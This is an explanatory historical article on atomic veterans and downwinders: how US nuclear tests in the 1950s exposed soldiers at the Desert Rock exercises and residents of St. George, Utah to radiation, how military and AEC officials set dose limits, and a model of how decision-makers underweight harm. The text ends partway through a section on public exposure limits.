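# Nuclear Test Exposure of Soldiers and Downwinders: How Rival States Underweighted Harm to Their Own People

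## What were the atmospheric tests, and how could they harm people?

Atmospheric nuclear tests were experimental explosions of nuclear weapons in the open air, set off on towers, on the ground, or from aircraft or balloons. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of them between 1945 and 1962, many on their own territory. Both governments put some of their own troops near the explosions, and wind carried fallout, the radioactive particles that an explosion leaves in the air, over farms and towns. Service members who took part are known as atomic veterans, and civilians who lived where the fallout came down are known as downwinders. For decades afterward, they and their governments disputed how much illness the tests had caused, what officials had known, and why officials had taken such risks with their own people.

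### The rivalry, 1945 to 1963

The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon on July 16, 1945, on a tower about 30 meters high in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. In August it dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. No other country had the weapon until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, a test site on the steppe of Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. The Korean War began in June 1950. In January 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons, began testing in Nevada.

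Each side then moved to thermonuclear weapons, which get part of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than bombs that only split heavy ones. In the fall of 1952, an American device left a crater nearly a mile across and 175 feet deep in Pacific coral, according to Dunning's AEC paper *Radiations from Fallout and Their Effects* (1957). On August 12, 1953, the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device at Semipalatinsk. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* (Drozdovitch, Lipikhina and colleagues, 2025) lists its yield as 400 kilotons (equal to 400,000 tons of TNT), about eighteen times that of the first Soviet bomb.

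In November 1958 both countries stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated over a ban. In 1961 the Soviet government abruptly announced that it would resume, and it exploded a device at Semipalatinsk the next day, according to Gladeck and Johnson's *For the Record* (1996), a history sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. More than 30 Soviet explosions followed by November, including the largest ever, which Gladeck and Johnson put at 58 megatons (equivalent to 58 million tons of TNT). The United States resumed underground testing that September and open-air testing in April 1962. On August 5, 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned their tests in the atmosphere and under water but allowed them underground.

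### How many tests

The United States conducted 101 atmospheric tests on its mainland, Trinity and 100 in Nevada. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 of them: Trinity, 48 explosions in Nevada on towers or at ground level, and 45 air bursts, with yields of up to 74 kilotons. It leaves out six safety tests that scattered plutonium nearby without a nuclear explosion, and one experiment with the force of about 36 grams of TNT. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* summary lists nearly 200 American tests, a figure that includes those at sea, most of them in the Pacific.

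Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues (2015), in *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing*, count 111 atmospheric tests at Semipalatinsk between 1949 and 1962, 86 in the air and 25 at the surface, with a combined yield of 6.58 megatons. Some sources give a total of 116 because they count more surface explosions. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* lists 30. The Soviet Union exploded its largest weapons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

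### The flash and the fallout

A nuclear explosion can irradiate people in two ways. The first is initial radiation, the gamma rays and neutrons that the fireball and rising cloud give off during the first minute. It weakens quickly with distance, and earth blocks much of it, so people can protect themselves by standing far away or sheltering. At several Nevada tests, according to Gladeck and Johnson, troops crouched in trenches 3.2 to 4.6 kilometers from ground zero, the point on the ground at or directly below the explosion.

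The radiation that remains after that minute is called residual radiation. Some of it comes from soil and structures near ground zero that neutrons have made radioactive, but most comes from the fragments of split atoms, the material of fallout. Soldiers who marched toward ground zero after a test could be exposed to both the flash and residual radiation, while downwinders lived too far away for the flash to matter and were exposed only to fallout.

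How much fallout lands nearby depends heavily on the height of the explosion. When the fireball touches the ground, Dunning explained, it melts or vaporizes large quantities of soil and draws them upward. The radioactive vapors condense in and on this debris as it cools. By the estimate Dunning cited, 50 to 90 percent of the particles are between 0.05 and 1 millimeter across, about the size of sand grains, and these drop out of the cloud within hours. In a high air burst, the vapors have little to condense on except fine dust and the remains of the bomb casing. The particles are then so small that most stay aloft and come down thinly over a very wide area. A 30-meter tower is much too short to keep a fireball of several kilotons off the ground, so a tower shot behaves like a surface explosion.

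The Semipalatinsk record fits this account. Grosche and colleagues identify the tests of August 1949, September 1951, August 1953 and August 1956 as the most damaging to people nearby. Drozdovitch and colleagues give heights of 30 meters above the ground for the first three and 93 meters for the last. Air bursts also deposited fallout, however. When Philippe and colleagues modeled the Nevada air bursts with the standard assumption about particle size, their model predicted about a tenth as much deposited radioactive iodine as estimates based on monitoring stations across the country. To match those estimates, they had to assume a wider range of sizes, with more large particles.

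Fallout also traveled far beyond the area just downwind of a test. In the same model, Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days, every contiguous state except Washington and Oregon. This is consistent with the radioactive contamination found in 1945 in strawboard that mills in Indiana and Iowa had made for packing X-ray film.

The danger from fallout declines quickly at first, then more slowly. For every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, the dose rate falls about tenfold. A spot that gives 10 roentgens an hour one hour after a test gives about 1 roentgen an hour at seven hours and 0.1 at forty-nine. Someone who stays outdoors there from the first hour to the seventh receives about as much radiation as they would in the rest of the week. An order to stay inside therefore prevents the most exposure in the first hours. If the warning comes the next morning, people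 who were outdoors have already received much of the dose.

### Doses, sickness and cancer

Records of the period use three units. The roentgen (R) measures the electric charge that X-rays or gamma rays produce in air. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and the rem adjusts that energy for how much biological damage the type of radiation does. For gamma rays, the three values are roughly equal. In modern units, 100 rad is 1 gray and 100 rem is 1 sievert. The average American now receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural and artificial sources, according to Pappas's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026).

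Test staff and some soldiers wore film badges, pieces of photographic film that darken in proportion to the radiation reaching them. The badges mainly recorded gamma rays. Most did not measure neutrons, and they could not detect radioactive material the wearer breathed in or swallowed.

A large dose of radiation over a short time causes radiation sickness. No symptoms appear below about 25 rem. Above that, the effects that Gladeck and Johnson list worsen steadily as the dose rises.

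| Dose to the whole body | Effect |
|---|---|
| 25–50 rem (0.25–0.5 sievert) | Fewer white blood cells |
| 75 rem (0.75 sievert) | Vomiting in one person in ten |
| 200 rem (2 sieverts) | Bone marrow damage; nausea within hours; hair loss within two or three weeks |
| 450 rem (4.5 sieverts) | Death of half of those exposed, within 30 days |
| 1,000 rem (10 sieverts) | Loss of the intestinal wall; death within one or two weeks |

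Cancer, by contrast, appears years later and strikes only some of the people exposed, and a tumor caused by radiation looks like any other. A larger dose makes cancer more likely. For protection purposes, regulators assume that the risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, which is called the linear no-threshold model. Gladeck and Johnson cite an estimate of 800 extra cancer deaths among 100,000 people who each receive 10 rem at once. If risk is proportional to dose, a million people who each receive 1 rem would also suffer 800 extra deaths, because the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, is the same million person-rem. About 180,000 of that million would die of cancer anyway. Eight hundred deaths is a disaster by most standards, but nobody could tell which deaths radiation had caused, and a careful study of a smaller group could easily miss the increase.

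Scientists still disagree about the risk at low doses. The estimates rest largely on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* recounts that one analysis of the survivors found a significant excess of solid cancers below 10 rem, while a later one found a significant excess in women only from about 12 rem and none in men below 30 rem. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports that a 2018 summary of the main low-dose studies rated 17 percent of them as strong support for the proportional model and another 17 percent as no support, with the rest in between or inconclusive. The Trump administration called the model "flawed" in 2025 and ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it. The commission kept it in its proposed rule of July 2026, saying that no alternative had enough agreement behind it. Pappas reports the commission's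 estimate that an extra 0.1 rem every year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. The model therefore has good evidence behind it at tens of rem, but is closer to a cautious convention at 1 rem or less.

### From grass to milk to the thyroid

Iodine-131 from fallout reached children through milk, a route of exposure that film badges could not record. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of the iodine passes into their milk. The thyroid, a small gland in the neck, uses iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive kind just as it absorbs the ordinary kind. Within a day, it holds roughly 10 to 30 percent of the iodine the body has taken in, according to *Characteristics of exposure to radioactive iodine during a nuclear incident*. A child's thyroid is smaller than an adult's, so the same amount of radioactive iodine delivers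 its energy to less tissue and the dose is higher. Many children also drink a lot of milk.

Drozdovitch and colleagues estimated thyroid doses for 3,183 people from settlements around Semipalatinsk, most of them under 21 when fallout first reached them. Their thyroids received an estimated average of 4.8 rad from fallout on the ground and 34 rad from radioactive iodine and related elements in food, chiefly fresh milk from cows and mares. Half the group received about 6 rad or less from food, but the highest estimate was 1,330 rad.

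Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so people receive nearly all of this dose within about two months. They can avoid much of it cheaply by drinking powdered milk or milk from elsewhere, or by feeding their cows stored hay. The risk also depends on the season. Animals around Semipalatinsk had no fresh local pasture from mid-October to April, so the Drozdovitch reconstruction includes no iodine from grazing for the tests of late October 1954. Protecting families in these ways requires someone to warn them or to choose the test date with them in mind.

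### What a decision to take the risk can mean

Most precautions at a test site cost time. The people in charge could wait for a better wind, move residents out or look for a more remote site, and meanwhile the rival kept working. A simple inequality describes the choice. A decider skips the precaution when

value of the time saved > *w* × *p* × *H*

Here *H* is the harm if it happens, *p* is the probability the decider assigns to it, and *w* is the weight the decider gives it. A *w* of 1 means the harm counts in full, as the decider's own stated standards require. A decider underweights self-harm when *w* is below 1 for harm to its own people.

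In a hypothetical test, waiting for a safe wind would take a week. Going ahead at once carries a 20 percent chance that fallout will give 25,000 people 1 rem each. At 8 deaths per 10,000 people per rem, that exposure would cause 20 deaths (*H*), so the expected number of deaths (*p* × *H*) is 4. The week is assumed to be worth 2, meaning that the decider would accept two expected deaths, counted in full, to avoid the delay.

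| Decider | Value of the week | *w* | *p* | *H* | *w* × *p* × *H* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything in full | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | Wait |
| Gives residents a quarter of the weight | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20 | 1 | Fire |
| Thinks a bad wind unlikely | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Fire |
| Leaves out most of the later cancers | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 | Fire |
| Accepts the risk at full weight | 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | Fire |

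The four decisions to fire look identical to anyone who sees only the explosion, but only one of them underweights the residents. Being too optimistic about the wind is a forecasting error, while leaving out cancers is a counting error that can remove all of the harm from the estimate. A decider who worries only about radiation sickness will set *H* at zero here, because 1 rem is far below the 25 rem at which symptoms begin.

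The decider who values the week at 6 has made neither kind of error. The choice may still be wrong, but the decider could defend it publicly to the people under the cloud, using the true numbers. Rivalry can lead directly to this choice, because a week is worth more when an opponent is close behind. Showing that officials underweighted the harm therefore requires evidence of what they privately estimated and what standards they professed, not just evidence that they were in a hurry.

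The errors also depend partly on the weight. Suppose a survey could correct the optimist's forecast from 5 percent to 20. A decider with *w* at 1 would then wait and be better off, so the survey is worth commissioning. A decider with *w* at 0.25 would fire on either forecast, and so has no reason to commission it. Ignorance about *p* and *H* can be innocent, but a low *w* also tends to produce it.

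## Why were American troops put near nuclear explosions, and who set the limits?

Between 1951 and 1957 the US Army held exercises called Desert Rock at the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) test site in Nevada. Soldiers and Marines watched nuclear explosions from trenches or open desert a few miles away, then advanced toward ground zero as they would in an attack. The AEC ran the site and was responsible for safety there, so in 1951 the Army had to keep its men as far back as the AEC required. By 1953 the Army was setting the limits itself, and it let soldiers stand closer and receive more radiation than the AEC normally allowed its own workers.

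### What the Army wanted to learn

In 1951, American officers were planning for a war in which both sides might use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, said that year that the United States could already drop an atomic bomb on enemy troops in the field without risk to its own. Nobody had tried this, and no American unit had ever attacked across ground where a bomb had just exploded. The Soviet army held its own exercise at Totskoye in 1954.

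According to the U.S. Army's *Exercise Desert Rock I*, the official report on the first exercise, commanders wanted to test their tactics, see what a bomb did to equipment and fortifications, teach soldiers about the weapon and observe their reactions to it. The planners imagined that two enemy armies had landed on the northwest coast in August 1951 and pushed the Americans back through California and Nevada. A bomb would break the enemy's front, and a fresh division would attack through the gap. One aim, also listed in the Army's *Exercise Desert Rock, information and guide*, was to send men through the area of the explosion "as soon after the burst as possible".

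The first exercise involved about 3,000 observers, 2,500 support troops and a battalion of the 11th Airborne Division. Later ones were part of larger operations. The Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that 10,600 Defense Department personnel took part in the 1952 test series. For 1953, *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE, 1953* (Ponton, Massie and colleagues, 1982) puts the number at 21,000. These totals include aircrews, camp staff and people helping with experiments. The mock attacks were smaller, with between 1,181 and 2,475 men at each of five shots in the spring of 1953, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE*. In 1955 the Army added a tank force. The Armored School's *Final Report of Test, Armored Task Force Participation, Exercise DESERT ROCK VI* (1955) describes its trials.

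### Before, during and after a shot

In the plan for the first exercise, the airborne battalion would dig a defensive position about 3,500 yards (3.2 kilometers) from ground zero, leave most of its combat equipment there with a film badge in every foxhole, and withdraw to seven miles (11 kilometers). On November 1, 1951, an aircraft dropped a 21-kiloton bomb while the men sat on the desert floor with their backs to it. Three seconds after the flash, they turned around to watch. They felt the heat and then two shock waves. The second frightened some men, who thought something had gone wrong.

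Trucks then took them forward. They found most of their equipment intact and saw sheep that had survived the explosion in foxholes. Columns of men marched toward ground zero, and at least one column came within 500 yards of it. They ate in the forward area, and their officers let them smoke. The U.S. Army reported an average film badge reading of 0.059 R and a maximum of 0.2 R. The average is about a tenth of the radiation dose an American now receives in a year from all sources.

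In 1953 the troops were much closer. After several days of classes and rehearsals, they got into trenches 3.2 to 3.7 kilometers from the tower before dawn on the day of a tower shot. When the shock wave had passed, they climbed out and followed a monitor carrying a radiation meter toward their objective. Afterward they toured a display of damaged vehicles, fortifications and sheep, usually stopping where the meter read 2.5 R an hour.

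This system depended on the wind, which changed at three of the four tower shots that DTRA describes in detail. At shot Nancy, on March 24, fallout came down between the troops and their objectives. One of the two groups turned aside to avoid it, but one group still encountered radiation of 14 R an hour. At that rate a man would receive 3 R, the AEC's limit for 13 weeks of work, in 13 minutes. At Badger, on April 18, the stem of the cloud drifted over some of the trenches. A battalion of Marines had advanced less than 460 meters when it was ordered to halt, presumably because dosimeters had passed 3 R, half the Army's limit for the whole series. By the time the battalion had left the trench area, some of its film badges had passed the full limit of 6 R, and the highest read 7.1 R. A week later, shot Simon yielded 43 kilotons, well above what was expected, and the wind shifted again. Monitors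 stopped one column 1.8 kilometers from ground zero, before it could reach its objective at about 750 meters.

The monitors found the radiation and turned men back at all three shots, but they could do nothing about fallout that reached the trenches first.

### What the psychologists found

Psychologists studied the troops from the start. The National Interest's *No Longer Classified* summarizes the work of the Human Resources Research Office, an Army contractor. The Army told the men little about the first exercise until shortly before it began, hoping to see honest reactions. More than 80 percent were untroubled by the coming exercise, and almost as many said they would have volunteered. Afterward, more than 70 percent thought they would "do all right" in a nuclear war, an 8 percent increase.

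When analysts from Johns Hopkins University's Operations Research Office questioned soldiers attached to polygraphs, however, the soldiers' physical responses showed more fear than their words or performance did. The level of fear was about the same as for a parachute jump.

In the U.S. Army report, the Army's own medical evaluators called the psychological results "highly indeterminate" and compared the exercise to a gigantic experiment whose outcome everyone knew beforehand. The troops were paratroopers with high morale, and they were unlikely to be hurt seven miles from the explosion. They had also amused themselves by inventing reactions to confuse the psychologists. Some felt like guinea pigs and asked why the Army needed them to prove the bomb's effects if it already knew them.

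The evaluators nevertheless wrote that soldiers had gained confidence, and that men would accept the weapon "without unreasoning fear" if instructors removed the mystery and played down the danger from radiation. So the exercises were partly meant to change what soldiers believed about radiation, and a frank account of delayed effects would have worked against that.

HumRRO also studied the 1952 exercise and found that it had not appreciably changed how men felt about atomic dangers. They reacted more strongly to questions about ordinary combat. HumRRO's researchers doubted that the exercises were worth their cost, but an official summary, *Military On-Site Training and Observation*, called the maneuvers "of real value" in training troops and commanders. It counted eighteen shots between 1951 and 1955 that the services had used for maneuvers or observation. Practice with monitors, helicopters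 and trenches may well have taught officers something. But by 1952 the Army's own researchers were telling it that it was learning very little about whether men would panic, and it moved the troops closer in 1953.

The last psychological test took place at shot Galileo in September 1957. Popular Science's *Operation Plumbbob and the Psychology of a Nuclear Blast* describes a company of 167 men from the 82nd Airborne Division, 100 of whom were to do tests after watching their first explosion. The Defense Nuclear Agency found from film badge records that only 86 took part. Right after the shot, these men took a rifle apart and put it back together, then went through an infiltration course.

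### From seven miles to 7,000 yards

The Army thought the first exercise had been too safe. Soldiers complained that the precautions had spoiled the realism, and the attacking columns had to wait while busloads of observers drove past. Early in 1952 the Defense Department asked the AEC to let troops stand 7,000 yards (6.4 kilometers) from ground zero at the next exercise, though the AEC kept its own test staff seven miles (11 kilometers) away.

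The main account of what followed is *The Bomb Tests*, a chapter in the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994. Inside the AEC, the Division of Military Application, which dealt with the armed services, was willing to agree, but Shields Warren, the physician who headed the Division of Biology and Medicine, objected on safety grounds.

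Warren conceded in *Draft Staff Paper on Troop Participation in Operation Tumbler-Snapper*, a memo to the director of the other division, that it was not his own division's job to set standards for the military or get in its way. But he wrote that the tests and the site were the AEC's responsibility "both in fact and in the public mind". His first reason for keeping troops seven miles away began with the Nevada site's great value to the AEC. He was apparently worried about the testing program as well as the soldiers, since an accident to troops could have turned the public against testing there.

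Dean sided with the military. He told the Defense Department in a memo, dated April 2, 1952 in a National Security Archive document list, that the AEC "would enter no objection" to 7,000 yards if the department took proper precautions. This wording left the decision to the military, although the AEC still ran the site.

The change of distance turned out not to be very dangerous in itself. *Analysis of radiation exposure for observers and maneuver troops*, a 1985 technical report, reconstructs doses of 0.011 to 0.37 rem for the 1952 exercise and finds that initial radiation was negligible. The dose limit for these troops was still 3 R in 13 weeks, the same as for AEC workers, and the most exposed group received about an eighth of it.

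Dean could therefore say he had been right about the distance. Officials in the Division of Military Application were also uneasy, though they had supported the military's request. Their internal review of the exercise questioned whether it was wise to depart from the AEC's standard and raised the possibility of "delayed" casualties. The military still asked for more.

### The military takes over

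The Defense Department next ordered a study of how close troops could safely be to a nuclear explosion in a peacetime maneuver. The study group reported in December 1952 that soldiers could receive higher doses than AEC workers because they would encounter radiation "very infrequently". It admitted that nobody had proved small doses harmless, but said there was no evidence that radiation within certain limits had injured anyone.

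The argument about frequency is reasonable. A worker who received 3 R every 13 weeks would accumulate 12 R in a year. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, a soldier who receives 6 R once and never returns runs half the added risk that the worker takes on in that year. A higher limit for soldiers therefore does not prove that planners gave them less weight. But the argument holds only if the soldier goes just once and someone knows what dose he received. It applied least well to the roughly 2,000 support troops at Camp Desert Rock, who stayed there and could attend more than one shot. The maneuver troops at shot Annie in March 1953 came from this group.

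The Defense Department also offered to take full responsibility for the safety of its troops. The AEC insisted on keeping general responsibility for the site, but agreed that the military would be responsible for troops and accompanying observers in the maneuver areas and would choose the safety criteria. It reasoned that only the Defense Department could judge what hazards soldiers must face in training. The AEC added that its own limits were realistic and that an operation exceeding them "may become a hazardous one". It asked for a copy of the Army's safety plan to see by how much the Army was exceeding the AEC's limits.

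The AEC thus told the military in writing that the higher limits might be hazardous, but let the military adopt them. For the spring of 1953, the limit for ordinary troops doubled to 6 R. The table below compares it with the other limits of the period, as ACHRE and the Defense Nuclear Agency give them.

| Year | People covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | AEC workers | 3 R in 13 weeks |
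| 1951 | AEC test staff, by unpublicized waiver | 3.9 R |
| 1952 | Desert Rock troops | 3 R in 13 weeks |
| 1953 | Desert Rock troops | 6 R in the test series |
| 1953 | Officer volunteers | 10 R at a test |
| 1957 | Desert Rock troops | 5 R in six months, at most 2 R of it from the explosion itself |
| 1957 | Test staff | 3 R in 13 weeks and 5 R in a year |
| Proposed by Britain and Canada | People at tests | 0.9 R in a week |
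| Proposed by General Cooney | Troops | 100 R in a single exposure |

The AEC began making exceptions before the Army did. In 1951 Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and helped manage the tests, asked Warren for "official but unpublicized authority" to let test staff receive up to 3.9 R. He agreed but warned that his division did "not look lightly upon radiation excesses". By the mid-1950s the AEC and the Defense Department had a regular procedure for waivers. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1956 that he did not believe that "overexposures are washed away by edict".

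The British and Canadians, who were partners in American testing, wanted a weekly limit of 0.9 R. This would have allowed more total exposure over 13 weeks than the AEC's limit of 3 R for the same period, but it would have prevented anyone from receiving a whole quarter's allowance in one morning, as people at a test easily could. The AEC objected that the weekly limit would make testing in Nevada impractical.

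Brigadier General James Cooney called the industrial and laboratory standards "infinitesimal" and recommended that the military accept 100 R in a single exposure. That is above the dose at which one person in ten vomits, and by later risk estimates it would eventually kill about 80 men in a battalion of 1,000. Cooney did not have those estimates, and the Army did not adopt his figure.

After 1953 the limits for troops moved back toward the AEC's, but in 1957 a soldier could still receive 10 R in a year, twice the annual limit for test staff. The minimum distance from the explosion now depended on the predicted yield. For a 10-kiloton tower shot, men in trenches had to be at least 2,600 yards away and men in the open at least 4,000. At the 44-kiloton shot Smoky, troops watched from 13 kilometers away, farther than in 1951. Investigators later found an unexplained cluster of leukemias among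 the participants in that test.

### The officers who chose their own distance

A few dozen trained staff officers volunteered to go much closer than anyone else. They calculated the effects of a bomb, worked out the minimum safe distance and then watched the explosion from there. ACHRE found six projects at the bomb tests that would now count as research on human subjects. The officers' project was one of only two that officials clearly treated that way at the time. The Army set the volunteers' limit at 10 R and stated that it did not intend the exposure to injure them.

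At the Badger test, twelve officers stood in a trench 1.8 kilometers from ground zero. After the explosion, radiation in the trench was 30 to 50 R an hour, enough to give them 10 R within 12 to 20 minutes, in addition to any dose from the explosion itself. They left on foot and met vehicles about 180 meters away. At the Simon test, eight more officers chose the same distance, and the bomb exceeded its expected yield. Seconds after the explosion, one of them measured 100 R an hour. The reading fell to 20 or 25 within a minute, and the group stopped to look at the equipment display on the way out.

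The volunteer officers' film badges showed an average of 14 R of gamma rays in 1953, already over the limit. A Defense Department memo, declassified decades later, put the true dose at "probably 24 rem initial gamma plus neutron radiation". The men would probably have noticed nothing at that dose, but by later risk estimates it gave each of them about a 2 percent chance of dying of a cancer caused by the radiation.

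These men knew more about nuclear weapons than almost any other soldiers, chose their own trench and had instruments with them, yet their average dose was more than twice their limit. Their experience suggests that the Army was overconfident in its calculations more than indifferent.

### One badge to a platoon

Ordinary soldiers had less protection from such errors because most of them had no badge. Defense Department data from 1994 show that only 2,282 of the 17,062 participants in the 1953 series, about 13 percent, are known to have received one. Because the Army surgeon general did not require units to report a one-time exposure, officers at Desert Rock decided to issue one badge to each platoon of maneuver troops and one to each busload of observers. The radiological safety organization was also short of pocket dosimeters, which the wearer can read on the spot.

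A single badge gives a fair reading for 30 men if they stay together in the same radiation. At Badger their doses differed. Some Marines exceeded 6 R, while others in the brigade completed their attack. A man had no record of his own dose if someone else wore his platoon's badge. The 6 R limit applied to the whole test series, but nobody kept a running total for most men, so the Army could not tell whether a man had already received part of his 6 R at an earlier shot.

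Radiation badge coverage was better by 1957, though uneven. All 7,226 Army participants that year wore badges, but only 540 of 2,417 Marines did, according to figures the Defense Nuclear Agency compiled in 1981. The agency counted 50 people with doses above 5 rem across the services and the Defense Department's civilians.

The Army's poor measurement of soldiers' radiation doses is better evidence of low concern than the 6 R limit, which the Army could defend by pointing out that soldiers came to Nevada only briefly. The Army gave out so few film badges in 1953 because the surgeon general's policy assumed that a single exposure at these levels was not worth recording. Cost and technical difficulty do not explain the shortage, since badges were cheap and both the AEC and the Army used them routinely.

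### Cancer twenty years later

Officials knew that radiation might cause disease long afterward. In 1947, the Veterans Administration had secretly begun preparing for radiation claims. At a 1950 meeting of the Defense Department's Committee on Medical Sciences, a military participant said that the services were now very interested in long-term effects. But he added that on missions from which many men would not return, the chance of cancer 20 years later was "just of no significance to us".

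This is harsh but not absurd as a statement about combat, since a 2 percent risk of cancer two decades later adds little to the danger for a bomber crew with an even chance of dying that week. At Desert Rock, however, everyone was supposed to survive, and delayed cancer was nearly all the harm that the safety rules still allowed. The speaker was discussing wartime missions before the Nevada exercises began, so the remark is not evidence of what the planners thought in 1953. But it does show how a military officer could know that radiation might cause cancer and still leave it out of the estimate.

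Some officials also worried that discussing such effects would do harm. At a 1949 meeting about a proposed nuclear-powered airplane, a Dr. Sells of the Air Force asked how to deal ethically with possible but unknown effects. He did not answer, but remarked that "we can create more anxiety by being scientifically scrupulous". Two years later, the Army's evaluators at the first Desert Rock exercise similarly proposed playing down the radiation hazard.

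The precautions worked against injuries that would appear at once. ACHRE judged that officials had been "remarkably successful" in preventing acute radiation effects. The available records show that only about 1,200 of the more than 200,000 service participants in all the American atmospheric tests received more than 5 rem, and that the average dose was below 1 rem. Even allowing for the missing badges, doses high enough to make men visibly ill would have been hard to overlook. ACHRE expected about 106 extra cancer deaths among all participants, far too few for anyone at the time to notice.

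The Navy's medical bureau took the less visible danger more seriously. In 1952 the Navy considered spraying radioactive material on ships to make radiation training more realistic. The bureau told the chief of naval operations that it appreciated the need for realism but could not approve, because sailors might take the material into their bodies and that hazard could be "serious enough to outweigh the advantages". It allowed only sealed radioactive sources, which were already common in basic training.

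The bureau made this decision in the same year that Dean overrode Warren, during the same war in Korea and the same rivalry with the Soviet Union. The Navy may have had less to lose by refusing, since it could still train with sealed sources, while the Army had no substitute for a real explosion. The medical bureau also had more power than Warren, because the Navy needed its approval, whereas Warren could only advise and the military had an ally in another division of the AEC.

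## What fell on Nevada and Utah, and what were residents told?

The AEC set a radiation limit of 3.9 R a year for civilians living near the Nevada test site, while in 1953 the Army allowed soldiers training there 6 R in a single test series. But the AEC could not control where civilians were, so it could only wait for a safe wind and warn people if the wind changed. On May 19, 1953, fallout from a test called Harry fell on St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people some 125 miles (200 kilometers) east of the explosion. No other Nevada test exposed the public to so much fallout, according to Rice's *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (2023).

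### The morning of May 19

Harry had a new hollow-core design, meant to get a large explosion from little nuclear material. It yielded 32 kilotons, which surprised its designers. According to the Nuclear Museum, that was 20 kilotons above the advisable level for limiting exposure. The bomb stood on a 300-foot (91-meter) tower, low enough to make heavy fallout likely.

The test managers delayed the test by at least a day for safety, though the length of the delay is unclear. Gordon Dunning of the AEC recalled in *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout* (1968) that a panel of meteorologists, physicians and other experts held the test for 72 hours, until the forecast put the fallout over mostly empty country to the northeast. The safety unit's journal, printed in Collison's *Radiological Safety Operation* (1953), begins on May 17 and mentions one postponement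 of 24 hours, that night. By the evening of May 18 the forecast looked good enough to go ahead.

The journal and an attached report by Frank Butrico, the Public Health Service officer who led the monitors in St. George, give this sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:05 | Harry explodes |
| 5:45 | The control point holds two mobile teams back while it works out the effect of a wind shift |
| 6:35 | After a reading of 0.14 R an hour at Groom Mine, about 30 miles from the tower, the control point orders residents there under cover |
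| 7:30 | Monitors ask people in Mesquite and Bunkerville, Nevada, to stay indoors; they release them at 8:15 |
| 7:45 | A roadblock begins work near St. George |
| 8:45 | Fallout begins in St. George |
| 9:10 | Monitors at the roadblock read 0.3 R an hour both inside and outside the cars |
| 9:25 | The control point tells Butrico to get the town under cover |
| 9:40 | Most residents are indoors |
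| 10:15 | The reading in town peaks at 0.32 R an hour |
| 11:25 | Residents may go out again |

Butrico's team missed the first 25 minutes of the fallout because they were checking cars. Some vehicles had driven through fallout farther west, and the monitors were sending about one in five to a service station for washing. From 8:45 more and more cars gave high readings. The monitors thought the cars arriving were more contaminated, until they measured the same level outside the cars as inside. Butrico then drove to Dixie College, where an automatic recorder had been measuring the fallout since it began. Collison conceded that roadblock duty had interfered "to some extent" with monitoring in the area.

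After Butrico received his instructions, the sheriff called the radio station in Cedar City, which broadcast the request, and school principals kept children inside at recess. Dunning attributed the quick response to earlier briefings for local officials and to the order coming from a sheriff everyone knew.

Staying indoors helped less than this efficiency suggests. Fallout had contaminated the first set of instruments, and a second team with clean ones measured 0.22 R an hour. At either level, two hours under cover could spare a person about half an R, a small part of what the ground would give off over the following months. Dunning admitted this in 1968, but added that the order had reduced how much dust people inhaled or got on their skin.

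### When did the warning come?

Historians dispute this timetable. According to Good's *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (2016), a history of the test, Butrico noticed the danger at about nine and called the test site, but got no clear direction. The cloud passed overhead while he was talking to the mayor. By noon he had showered and changed his clothes on the test site's advice, and he later regretted not passing that advice on. In this account, the AEC's recommendation that residents stay indoors for three hours came only that afternoon. Rice discusses allegations that the AEC falsified a report to misstate when the warning came and how well it worked. He told St. George News that there had been "persistent efforts over time to really whitewash this timeline".

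The official documents agree, but they are not independent. William Johnson, the test site's off-site operations officer, circulated Butrico's report eleven days after the test, and Dunning quoted it in 1968. A mine operator near Orderville, Utah, told Butrico that he had heard about St. George on the radio at about 9:45, which supports a morning warning. This would be good evidence from an outsider if it did not also come from Butrico's report. The documents also include details that a forger would probably have left out, such as the contaminated instruments and the monitors' slowness to recognize the fallout. A morning warning therefore seems more likely than an afternoon one, but the time of 9:25 is not established.

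The difference matters because the air was most radioactive in the morning. Air samples in St. George averaged 4.17 microcuries of radioactivity per cubic meter between 6:10 and 11:30, then 2.38 until mid-afternoon. People who got no warning until the afternoon would have been outdoors when levels were highest. Even on the official timetable, fallout came down for almost an hour before most people were inside, and officials let them out again while radioactivity in the air was still more than half the morning's average.

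### How close St. George came to the limit

The AEC had more than one exposure limit for the public. Its staff paper *Radiological Safety Criteria for the Nevada Test Site* gives the limit as 3.9 R in any one year and proposes adding a second, 10 R in ten years. The paper describes both as "operational guides" and says that exposures somewhat above them would not be hazardous. At the start of the 1953 series, Dunning gave reporters a figure of 3 R in ten weeks.

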